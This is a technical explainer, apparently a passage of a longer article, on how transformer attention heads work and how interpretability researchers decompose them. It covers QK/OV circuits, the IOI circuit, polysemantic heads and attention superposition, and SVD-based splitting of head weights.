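# Splitting attention heads into shared query-key features and value features

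## What an attention head computes and how circuits are drawn from heads

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and each transformer layer has several heads that run in parallel. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. They usually explain a behaviour with a circuit, which is a set of model components and the connections between them that produce the behaviour. In language models, those components are very often whole attention heads.

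A head has a matching side, which determines which positions it takes information from, and a carrying side, which determines what information it takes and how that information enters the later position. The two sides have separate weights, so researchers can study them separately and look for pieces of either that recur in several heads.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector with an embedding matrix. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. A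 layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one number per token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Since layers only add to the stream, what a component adds stays there until a later component cancels it, and a late layer can take input directly from a very early one. A component that adds to the stream is called a writer, and a later component that takes input from the stream is called a reader. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and every weight matrix to match would not change what the model computes. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates.

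Layer normalisation rescales the vector before a layer reads it from the stream. Everything in this step except one scaling factor, which depends on the input, can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The usual formulas for heads leave out this factor and the bias terms.

### One head, step by step

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is the standard test case in this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Each head has four weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map a 768-dimensional vector to a 64-dimensional one, and $W_O$ maps a 64-dimensional vector back to 768 dimensions.

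Take a position $q$, the destination, and a position $k$, a possible source, with residual stream vectors $x_q$ and $x_k$. The head computes a query $W_Q x_q$ at the destination and a key $W_K x_k$ at the source. Their dot product is the attention score:

$$s_{qk} = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) = x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k$$

The head does this for every source. It then divides the scores by the square root of the head dimension (8 in GPT-2 small) and sets the score of every position after $q$ to minus infinity, so that no token can draw on text that follows it, as *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) sets out. A softmax turns the row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

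$$A_{qk} = \frac{\exp(s_{qk}/8)}{\sum_{j \le q} \exp(s_{qj}/8)}$$

Meanwhile the head computes a value $W_V x_k$ at each source. It averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$, and adds this to the residual stream at the destination:

$$o_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_O W_V x_k$$

In both formulas the weights appear only as products. $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ is the head's QK circuit, which determines how strongly one position attends to another. $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is its OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position and how it writes that information. The names come from Elhage and colleagues, who often extend both products through the embedding and unembedding matrices so that they relate tokens to tokens. Some papers store the weights transposed and write the first product as $W_Q W_K^T$, which is the same quantity.

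Both matrices are 768 by 768, but $W_{QK}$ takes in two vectors and returns a number, while $W_{OV}$ takes in one vector and returns another. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) therefore uses singular value decomposition to analyse $W_{QK}$ as a pair of reading bases, and analyses $W_{OV}$ by its eigenvectors.

Both have rank at most 64, because their input is reduced to a vector of 64 numbers before it produces any output. The score depends on $x_k$ only through the key, so changing $x_k$ without changing the key leaves the score the same. At least 704 of the 768 dimensions therefore have no effect on a given head's key, and the same holds for its query and value. The fraction of dimensions a head can use is smaller in wider models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is 64 of 2,048, based on the sizes given in *Flag Varieties* (2026).

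The products also matter because the factors are not unique. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, and $W_K$ by the transpose of $M$'s inverse, leaves $W_Q^T W_K$ unchanged. An individual entry of a query vector, such as the 37th, therefore has no meaning by itself.

Holding a head's attention weights fixed at their values on some input makes the head a linear function of the residual stream, so it is reasonable to study the OV circuit without the QK circuit. The separation also limits what one head can do. In a one-layer model, the attention pattern depends on the source and destination tokens, while the effect on the prediction depends only on the source and predicted tokens. Elhage and colleagues note that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and they found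 that such errors were common in small trained models.

Newer architectures complicate the formulas. Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the matrix between $x_q$ and $x_k$ varies with the distance between the two tokens. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of key and value weights while each keeps its own query and output weights.

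### How heads add up and feed one another

Software usually joins the results of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. That matrix splits into a block per head, so the attention layer's output is just a sum over heads $h$:

$$\sum_h \sum_k A^h_{qk}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_k$$

The layer adds the heads' outputs together, but it computes each $A^h$ with a separate softmax. A higher score for one position therefore reduces the attention to all other positions in the same head, but has no effect on the attention in other heads. Suppose two heads each attend to the same two positions, and in both heads the first position's scaled score is 2 higher than the second's. Each head then gives the first position 88% of its attention. If the difference were instead 4 in one head and 0 in the other, the first position would get 98% and 50%, an average of 74%, even though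 the total difference is the same.

An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, because the later head reads the stream through three matrices. In Q-composition, the later head's $W_Q$ reads what the earlier head wrote, which changes what the destination matches. In K-composition, $W_K$ reads it, which changes how a source responds to queries. Both alter the later head's attention pattern. In V-composition, $W_V$ reads it, and the later head passes on the earlier head's output. The pair then behaves like an additional "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV circuit is the product of the two OV circuits. Researchers have several measures of how strongly two given heads compose.

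The best-known case is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A then occurs again, an induction head raises the probability of B. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends one position back and writes at B's position that A came before. The induction head computes its key at B's position from this information. The query from the second A matches that key, so the head attends to B and copies it. This use of one head's output in a later head's keys is called K-composition.

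### Features, ablation and patching

Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a word being a name or a passage being in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively favoured defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The working assumption is that features correspond to directions, so an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

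A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but the interference does little harm when features are rarely active together. In one toy experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, although the researchers say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

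A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to recover features from superposition. It learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which often has many times more directions than the vector has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the hypothesis behind the method, that dense activations are sparse combinations of a larger number of meaningful directions. An accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the model uses the SAE's directions.

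Features can also describe what heads do. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes a copying head as one whose OV circuit maps a feature X to a feature that makes the model output X. A previous-token head maps X to "the previous token was X". The QK circuit of an induction head pairs X on the query side with "the previous token was X" on the key side.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it. Ablation sets an activation to zero or replaces it with its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces it with the value it had on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" while inserting activations from "The Louvre is in". Any shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" then comes from components that handle the landmark, since components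 that only register an English sentence about a place have no effect. Patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one tests whether an activation is necessary, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. These tests can disagree, because corrupting one of two heads changes nothing if either is enough for the behaviour, and restoring one changes nothing if both are required. Path patching is narrower, changing the activation only for one chosen receiver, such as the queries of a particular later head.

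### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example of a circuit whose nodes are whole heads. In its task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of John's name, and END is the last token of the prompt. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave IO a higher logit than S 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

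The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching. Three name movers had the largest positive direct effect on the logits. These heads attend from END to IO and copy the name. To test the copying, the researchers passed name tokens through each name mover's OV circuit. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Four S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries and turn their attention away from John. The S-inhibition heads' values carry information from duplicate-token and induction heads at S2, and the induction heads' keys carry information from previous-token heads. The circuit thus uses all three kinds of composition. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

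| Class | Heads | Main attention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 → S1 | Copies information about S one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 → S1 | Signals that S has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 → token after S1 | Gives the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END → S2 | Lowers the name movers' attention to S |
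| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END → IO | Raises the logit of IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END → IO | Lowers the logit of IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END → names, mostly IO | Most copy names; as a group they take over if the name movers are missing |

That makes 26 heads in seven classes. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* has 28.)

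To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. When they knocked out every head outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained. They left the MLPs in place, and the model fails the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit explains only the heads' contribution.

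Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. The researchers therefore also required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. The circuit met this requirement for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a greedy search found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the entire original effect. Those sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

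The task doesn't require the circuit that GPT-2 small uses. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads on a symbolic version with six names, and it reached perfect accuracy. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names' directions and the other roughly their difference, so the repeated name mostly cancelled out. IOI in GPT-2 small is still a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it for an audit with sparse features.

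Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. They built prompts that reverse one or both signals and patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the name signal reversed, to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed. The effects are therefore roughly additive, and the position signal has the larger effect. The circuit diagram represents both signals with a single edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries.

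## Why a whole head can be the wrong unit

One edge between heads can carry two signals, as in the IOI circuit. Researchers still have good reasons to draw circuits from whole heads. The transformer's design separates heads, and predictions about individual heads have often held up in experiments.

### The case for the head

Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, a layer's heads form what researchers call a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles them out and encourages features to align with them during training. Each head has its own softmax, so in general no rotation can mix the heads without changing the layer's output. Reasoning from toy models, Olah expects a sufficiently important attention behaviour to get its own head if the model has enough capacity, and less important behaviours to share heads and be harder to interpret.

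The argument is weaker for the carrying side. Suppose two heads attend to the same positions with the same weights $A_{qk}$. Their combined output is

$$\sum_k A_{qk} W^1_{OV} x_k + \sum_k A_{qk} W^2_{OV} x_k = \sum_k A_{qk}\,(W^1_{OV} + W^2_{OV})\,x_k$$

When two heads have the same attention pattern, only the sum of their OV circuits matters. Part of one OV circuit could be moved to the other without changing the model's output, as long as neither exceeds its maximum rank. Softmax therefore separates two heads only to the extent that they attend differently.

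The experimental evidence doesn't depend on this argument. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) cites work by Olsson and colleagues, who ablated induction heads in models of various sizes and designs. This impaired in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reports narrower effects. Its method scores heads by how well they align with directions for a chosen property, such as colours or numbers. Negating the selected heads reduced performance on tasks involving that property, and strengthening them made the property more common in the model's output.

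Heads of the same class can also behave differently. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared two induction heads in GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5. They suspected that 5.1 needs a match of at least two tokens, as when "ABC" appears and "AB" then occurs again, while 5.5 needs only one. On random repeated sequences, they measured each head's attention to the token that induction would copy. Attention in head 5.1 rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the match grew longer, while in 5.5 it was already at 0.7 for short matches. They then took real text with longer matches and replaced a token so that only one still matched. Attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but was still 0.43 in 5.5.

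These experiments show that a head has a certain role, but not whether it has others. Olah argues that a head can be a useful unit even if it occasionally does other things, because if it mostly does one thing, the other behaviours will interfere little. He thinks that most induction heads are like this and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case, though he bases this on informal inspection of random text.

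He also gives a warning from Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. A plausible account began to emerge, but it failed when he returned to the full range of training text, where the components he had studied often did mainly other things.

### A head with three jobs

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. HeadVis is an interactive tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text and which features contribute to its scores and outputs. They examined an early-layer head already known from a study of how the model predicts line breaks. At a newline token, this head attends to the previous newline and, together with character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the width of the line.

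On ordinary text, the same head also attends between the pieces of split years and between the pieces of long words. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit remainder, so in "1776" the head attends from "776" back to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" back to "interpret". These three behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

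Different tokens can produce similar queries and keys, so three kinds of token pair may not be three behaviours. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the query, key and output for each pair of positions where the head's output was largest. They ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, separately on the queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three.

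The researchers use PCA to generate hypotheses and warn against using it as a test, because it can mislead in two ways. First, clusters can differ along a direction that has no effect on the attention score. For instance, if the keys for years and the keys for words differ only in a direction perpendicular to every query, the plot will show two clusters even though their scores are identical. Second, behaviours can be separable only in directions with too little variance to appear in the plot. The researchers are "fairly confident" that this head is polysemantic because the clusters match what they saw in the text. A more direct test would split the head into parts that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original.

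Identifying a behaviour also doesn't establish its limits. For individual years, the researchers broke the attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key features. The main pair matched a feature for the year's last three digits with a feature for the token "1", which suggested a behaviour covering every year from 1000 to 1999. They then varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed this cutoff.

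Heads like this one make ablation results harder to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts unrelated functions at once, so the result shows that the head is important but not what it does. An experiment restricted to line breaks would avoid mixing these effects, but it would not reveal that the head also handles years and split words.

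### Several behaviours or one general rule

A head can look polysemantic because researchers have described it too narrowly. Olah gives the example of a neuron that has only one function. It seems at first to detect golden retrievers, but later turns out to respond to several breeds with floppy, U-shaped ears.

The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an example of this. Earlier work found that this middle-layer head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. But when Luger and colleagues looked at the text that activates the head most strongly, they found no multiple-choice questions. The examples included a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, and the attention patterns only vaguely suggested what these had in common. PCA didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each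 formed one continuous cloud.

The features behind the scores suggested a common rule. In every example the researchers examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended position. They found key-side features that marked some content as relevant and query-side features that indicated the model was about to produce that kind of content. In a multiple-choice question, the key-side feature was a "correct answer" feature, and the query-side feature indicated that the model was about to give an answer.

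However, each example used a different set of features, so the head could still have many behaviours that follow the same template. To check, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The features they found also represented relevant content, but many were unrelated to multiple choice. These features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close together. The query side showed the same pattern. In the same analysis of the line-width head's year behaviour, all the nearest features were about years.

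This is reasonable evidence for one general rule, since the head's weights treat the features as similar. But Luger and colleagues call it only their "best guess". They checked a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to predict what the head will do on new text. A phrase like "relevant content" could fit many things after the fact.

A third head was harder to classify. Luger and colleagues gave it 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim they are all in the same country, when one is not. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The head therefore seems to suppress attention between members of the same set. In ordinary text, some of its strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved places from a single region with no odd one out. The researchers believe they found part of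 what the head does with places but could not separate that part cleanly from the rest.

### A survey of GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how common polysemantic heads are by inspecting all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained an SAE on the outputs of the 12 heads joined into one vector, before multiplication by $W_O$. Each SAE feature is then a direction $d_i$ in this joined space, made up of one slice $d_{i,h}$ per head. The length of a head's slice, as a share of the total, serves as its head loading:

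$$\ell_{i,h} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,h} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

A loading near 1 means the feature comes almost entirely from one head. For every head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest loadings, read the text that activates them, and judged whether the features were related.

All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. From this, Kissane and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. The features for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of certain web links. To check this without using SAEs, the researchers built a dataset for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, ablating 10.2 increased the model's prediction error more than ablating any other head in the layer.

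The 90% figure depends heavily on human judgement about which features belong together. A feature in this kind of SAE writes in only one direction, so a behaviour that copies many different things must appear as many features. Luger and colleagues make this point about copying and about succession, which means continuing a sequence such as a run of numbers. A head like the answer-selection head could easily fail the survey if whoever examines its ten features doesn't notice what they share, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some heads with a single role. A head that passed might also have other jobs, because ten features are a small sample. The survey is good evidence that single-purpose heads are uncommon in GPT-2 small, but it doesn't establish the exact proportion.

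The same ambiguity arises in work on translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies heads in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models that matter for several relations between tokens, across different languages and grammatical phenomena. The paper suggests that these "general-purpose" heads add a component to the residual stream that is useful for several tasks. If so, some of them may perform one broad function instead of several narrow ones.

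### One job across several heads

A single behaviour can also involve several heads, so looking at only one may be misleading. The simplest models of this use skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if token A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C". For example, the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" give two skip-trigrams with the same source token, "keep".

Anthropic's interpretability team studied rules like these in May 2023 by training small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The team called a set of rules "OV-incoherent" if several current tokens attend back to the same source but require different predictions.

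One head can't implement both rules without the errors described earlier, and a short calculation shows why. Let $d(t)$ be the amount by which the head's OV circuit favours "mind" over "bay" when it attends fully to token $t$, and suppose that other tokens in the context favour neither. If the current token is "in" and "keep" occurred earlier, the head's preference for "mind" is

$$a\,d(\text{keep}) + b\,d(\text{in})$$

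where $a$ and $b$ are its attention weights on the two tokens. If "keep" is absent, the head should have no preference, and this requires $d(\text{in}) = 0$, because softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention. The same reasoning gives $d(\text{at}) = 0$. What remains is a positive number times $d(\text{keep})$, whether the current token is "in" or "at". A head that favours "mind" in one case must therefore favour it in the other.

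Anthropic's team worked out in July 2023 that two heads can solve the problem exactly. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts the word that would complete the rule, as if "keep" had occurred. If "keep" is present, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the negative of head 0's output.

| Earlier text | Current token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
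|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "keep" | in | Raises "mind" | Writes nothing | Favours "mind" |
| Contains "keep" | at | Raises "bay" | Writes nothing | Favours "bay" |
| No "keep" | in | Raises "mind" | Lowers "mind" equally | No preference |
| No "keep" | at | Raises "bay" | Lowers "bay" equally | No preference |

Head 1 only has to score "keep" higher than the current token. If the scaled score for "keep" is 5 higher, "keep" gets more than 99% of the attention the two tokens share, so head 1 barely reduces head 0's prediction. If "keep" is missing, the current token gets that attention instead.

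Studying either head alone would be misleading. Head 0 appears to predict "mind" after every "in", whatever came before, and head 1 appears to suppress the same word. A researcher looking at what head 1 writes when it attends to "keep" would find nothing, even though that attention allows the model to predict "mind". Luger and colleagues note that their own analyses can't detect this kind of priority rule, because they consider one pair of positions at a time and the rule depends on competition between sources.

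The trained models divided the roles less cleanly than this solution does. Each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams, so neither specialised fully in predicting or cancelling.

### Shared work and attention superposition

The May 2023 experiments seemed to show attention superposition, because the models encoded each rule across at least two heads when there were more incompatible rules than heads. The two-head solution weakened that interpretation, because the same two heads can handle many such rules without error. The layer can naturally be described as an ordinary division of labour, in which one head predicts a completion and the other cancels it when the source is absent. Anthropic's team said in July that they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best name for their example.

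Comparing the number of rules with the number of heads can mislead even when there is only one head. Consider a task in which the context contains two signals, each chosen from four, and the correct next token depends on which pair occurs. The task seems to need ten rules, one for each possible pair, counting repeats and ignoring order. A single head can implement them all by dividing its attention equally between the two signals. Suppose attending fully to a signal adds 3 to the logit for that signal repeated and 2 to the logit for each pair that combines it with another signal. If the context contains signals 1 and 2, the correct pair gets 2, the repeated pairs 1-1 and 2-2 get 1.5 each, and every other pair gets 1 or less. If signal 1 occurs twice, the pair 1-1 gets 3 and no other pair gets more than 2. Larger weights would make the predictions as confident as necessary. The head produces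 all ten rules from a single map with four inputs, without superposition.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for distinguishing polysemanticity, which is an observation about a component, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Even when every component looks like a mixture, a change of basis can recover all the features, provided there are no more features than dimensions. The essay applies the distinction to attention heads as well as neurons, although its author has no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model and thinks superposition probably causes much of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability research, similarly divides the older idea of a distributed representation into composition and superposition.

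An attention behaviour is distributed if several heads carry it out together. Attention superposition also requires the layer to implement more attention behaviours than it has heads, by spreading them over the heads. Name copying in the IOI circuit is distributed over three name mover heads, but it is clear from each head alone.

Anthropic's team built a toy model in January 2024 that comes closer to the stricter definition. They generated five attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and OV circuit $W_i$, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. Each behaviour has a head loading $m_{hi}$ on each head $h$, and the model uses the same loadings to mix the patterns and the OV circuits. The sum of the two heads is then

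$$\sum_h \Big(\sum_i m_{hi} A_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j m_{hj} W_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i W_j$$

where $A_i W_j$ means using pattern $i$ to move what OV circuit $j$ copies, and $m_i$ is the pair of loadings for behaviour $i$. A perfect copy would keep the terms with $i = j$ and remove all the others. This would take five perpendicular vectors in two dimensions, which is impossible, so some interference between behaviours is unavoidable. The trained model arranged the five vectors in a pattern much like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This happened mainly when the OV circuits were sparse, which makes the interference terms smaller.

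The toy model received ready-made attention patterns and mixed them linearly. Real heads have to compute their patterns from queries and keys through a softmax, and this part of the architecture gives heads their special status. The experiment shows that superposition over heads can store attention behaviours, but not that language models use it. Luger and colleagues express the same doubt about toy models in general, including Anthropic's.

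Evidence from trained language models is mixed. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report "significant evidence of attention superposition", partly because learned features confined to one head performed worse than features that could use several. But the same result would be expected if heads often share a job, whether or not the layer has more jobs than heads. In the later study, Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition occurs but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any individual head but clear when several are viewed together. They would also be interested in a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads whose strong activity looks like something else. The line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself.

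A head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron in an MLP writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in as many directions as it has dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small), so later components can distinguish its behaviours from its output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head works this way. If its three behaviours use separate directions, analysing that head's weights alone may be enough to separate them.

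## Splitting one head by the singular vectors of its weights

A head's channels, the 64 entries of its queries, keys and values, are arbitrary, so splitting its weights by channel need not separate its behaviours.

### Why single channels have no fixed meaning

The attention score is a dot product, so it is the sum of 64 terms, one for each channel (entry) of the query and key. Multiplying $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix $M$, and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^T$, changes these terms without changing the score, so the terms should not be treated as separate tests that the head performs. For example, in a head with two channels, a query of (3, 1) and a key of (2, −1) give terms of 6 and −1, for a score of 5. One choice of $M$ adds the second query entry to the first and subtracts the first key entry from the second. The query becomes (4, 1), the key becomes (2, −3), and the terms become 8 and −3. The score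 is still 5, but the first channel's term has changed from 6 to 8, so that channel has no well-defined contribution to the score.

The value and output weights have the same freedom. Replacing $W_V$ with $NW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$, for any invertible $N$, leaves $W_O W_V$ unchanged. We can choose $N$ independently of $M$.

Rotary position embeddings restrict this freedom on the matching side. They group the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score for two tokens a distance $d$ apart is $(W_Q x_q)^T R_d\, W_K x_k$, where $R_d$ is the net rotation. A change of basis preserves every score only if $M$ commutes with $R_d$ at every distance. Such an $M$ can rotate or rescale the two entries within a pair, but it can't mix different pairs. If all 64 entries rotate, this reduces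 the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. The rotation speed then identifies each pair, but the two entries within a pair still have no fixed identity. Values and outputs keep their full freedom, because rotary embeddings don't affect them.

### Ranked pairs of directions

Since $M$ and $N$ cancel in the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, anything computed from the products alone avoids the problem. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the QK circuit as a sum of at most 64 pieces, and the score as a sum of matching terms:

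$$W_{QK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T, \qquad s_{qk} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\,(u_i^T x_q)(v_i^T x_k)$$

The query-side directions $u_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the key-side directions $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive and in decreasing order. A term is large when the destination has a large component along $u_i$ and the source has a large component along $v_i$, so each pair of directions is a candidate query-key feature. Flipping the signs of both directions leaves the term unchanged, so only their relative sign matters.

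The SVD of the OV circuit similarly pairs a direction the head reads with one it writes, so each pair is a candidate value feature. With rotary embeddings, a head has a different QK decomposition for every distance $d$ between query and key, because $R_d$ is part of the product.

An early result suggested that a head may need very few directions for a particular task. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. Its "correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right option and copy it, much like the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used SVD to reduce these heads' queries, keys and values to three dimensions each without losing performance on the answer labels. The query and key dimensions seemed to represent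 an item's place in a list, but this only partially explained the heads' behaviour when the labels were random letters.

### How many directions a score needs

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella proposed a more general rule and tested it on GPT-2 small. They expected that when a head attends because of particular content in two tokens, only a few of the 64 terms would account for the score, and that these terms would vary with the input.

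Suppose a head must learn to give a high score to a destination vector $x$ and a source vector $y$. Among rank-one matrices of a given norm, the one that scores this pair highest is proportional to $xy^T$, so training may produce a piece with $u_i$ along $x$ and $v_i$ along $y$. If the head has to recognise several pairs, each pair can have its own piece when the destination vectors are perpendicular to one another and so are the source vectors. In practice they may be only nearly perpendicular, and each pair would then use a few singular directions instead of one. Franco and Crovella suggest this as a possible mechanism but do not prove it.

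To count the terms that matter, the researchers discarded the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1, so the rule keeps 9 and 6. They applied this rule on 256 IOI prompts, wherever a head gave more than half its attention to one source. They left out attention to the first token, where heads often attend when they have nothing to move. The rule typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. The counts were also low on 256 short pieces of ordinary text.

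The same directions recurred across prompts, and the number each head used fitted its known role. The S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. The previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one, which may be enough to recognise an adjacent position. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that checks whether two tokens are identical. For the name mover 9.9, Franco and Crovella took the 12 pairs of directions that appeared in at least 100 cases and measured how much of each token's vector lay in the space spanned by their key-side directions. This measure cleanly separated names from other words. They also used singular directions to trace signals between heads, and removing a signal usually made the model worse at IOI.

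The rule can discard large terms even when the count is low. If a score consists of ten terms of +5 and nine of −5, the rule keeps only one of them, even though all 19 are the same size. The rule also never keeps a negative term. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend, and they found that heads used an entirely different set of directions in those cases. The directions the rule keeps are therefore better at explaining why a head attends to a token than why it ignores one.

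### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

A direction can contribute to a score without affecting what the model predicts. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, therefore selected directions in GPT-2 small by their effect on the output. They first had to include the bias terms that GPT-2 adds to its queries, keys and values. They did this by adding an entry of 1 to each residual stream vector and extending the matrices to match, as Franco and Crovella also do for the QK circuit. The score becomes

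$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & x_q^T\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b_Q^T b_K & b_Q^T W_K\\ W_Q^T b_K & W_Q^T W_K\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ x_k\end{pmatrix}$$

where $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are the query and key biases. This augmented matrix still has rank 64, while the one for the OV circuit has rank 65. The researchers augmented the MLP matrices in the same way.

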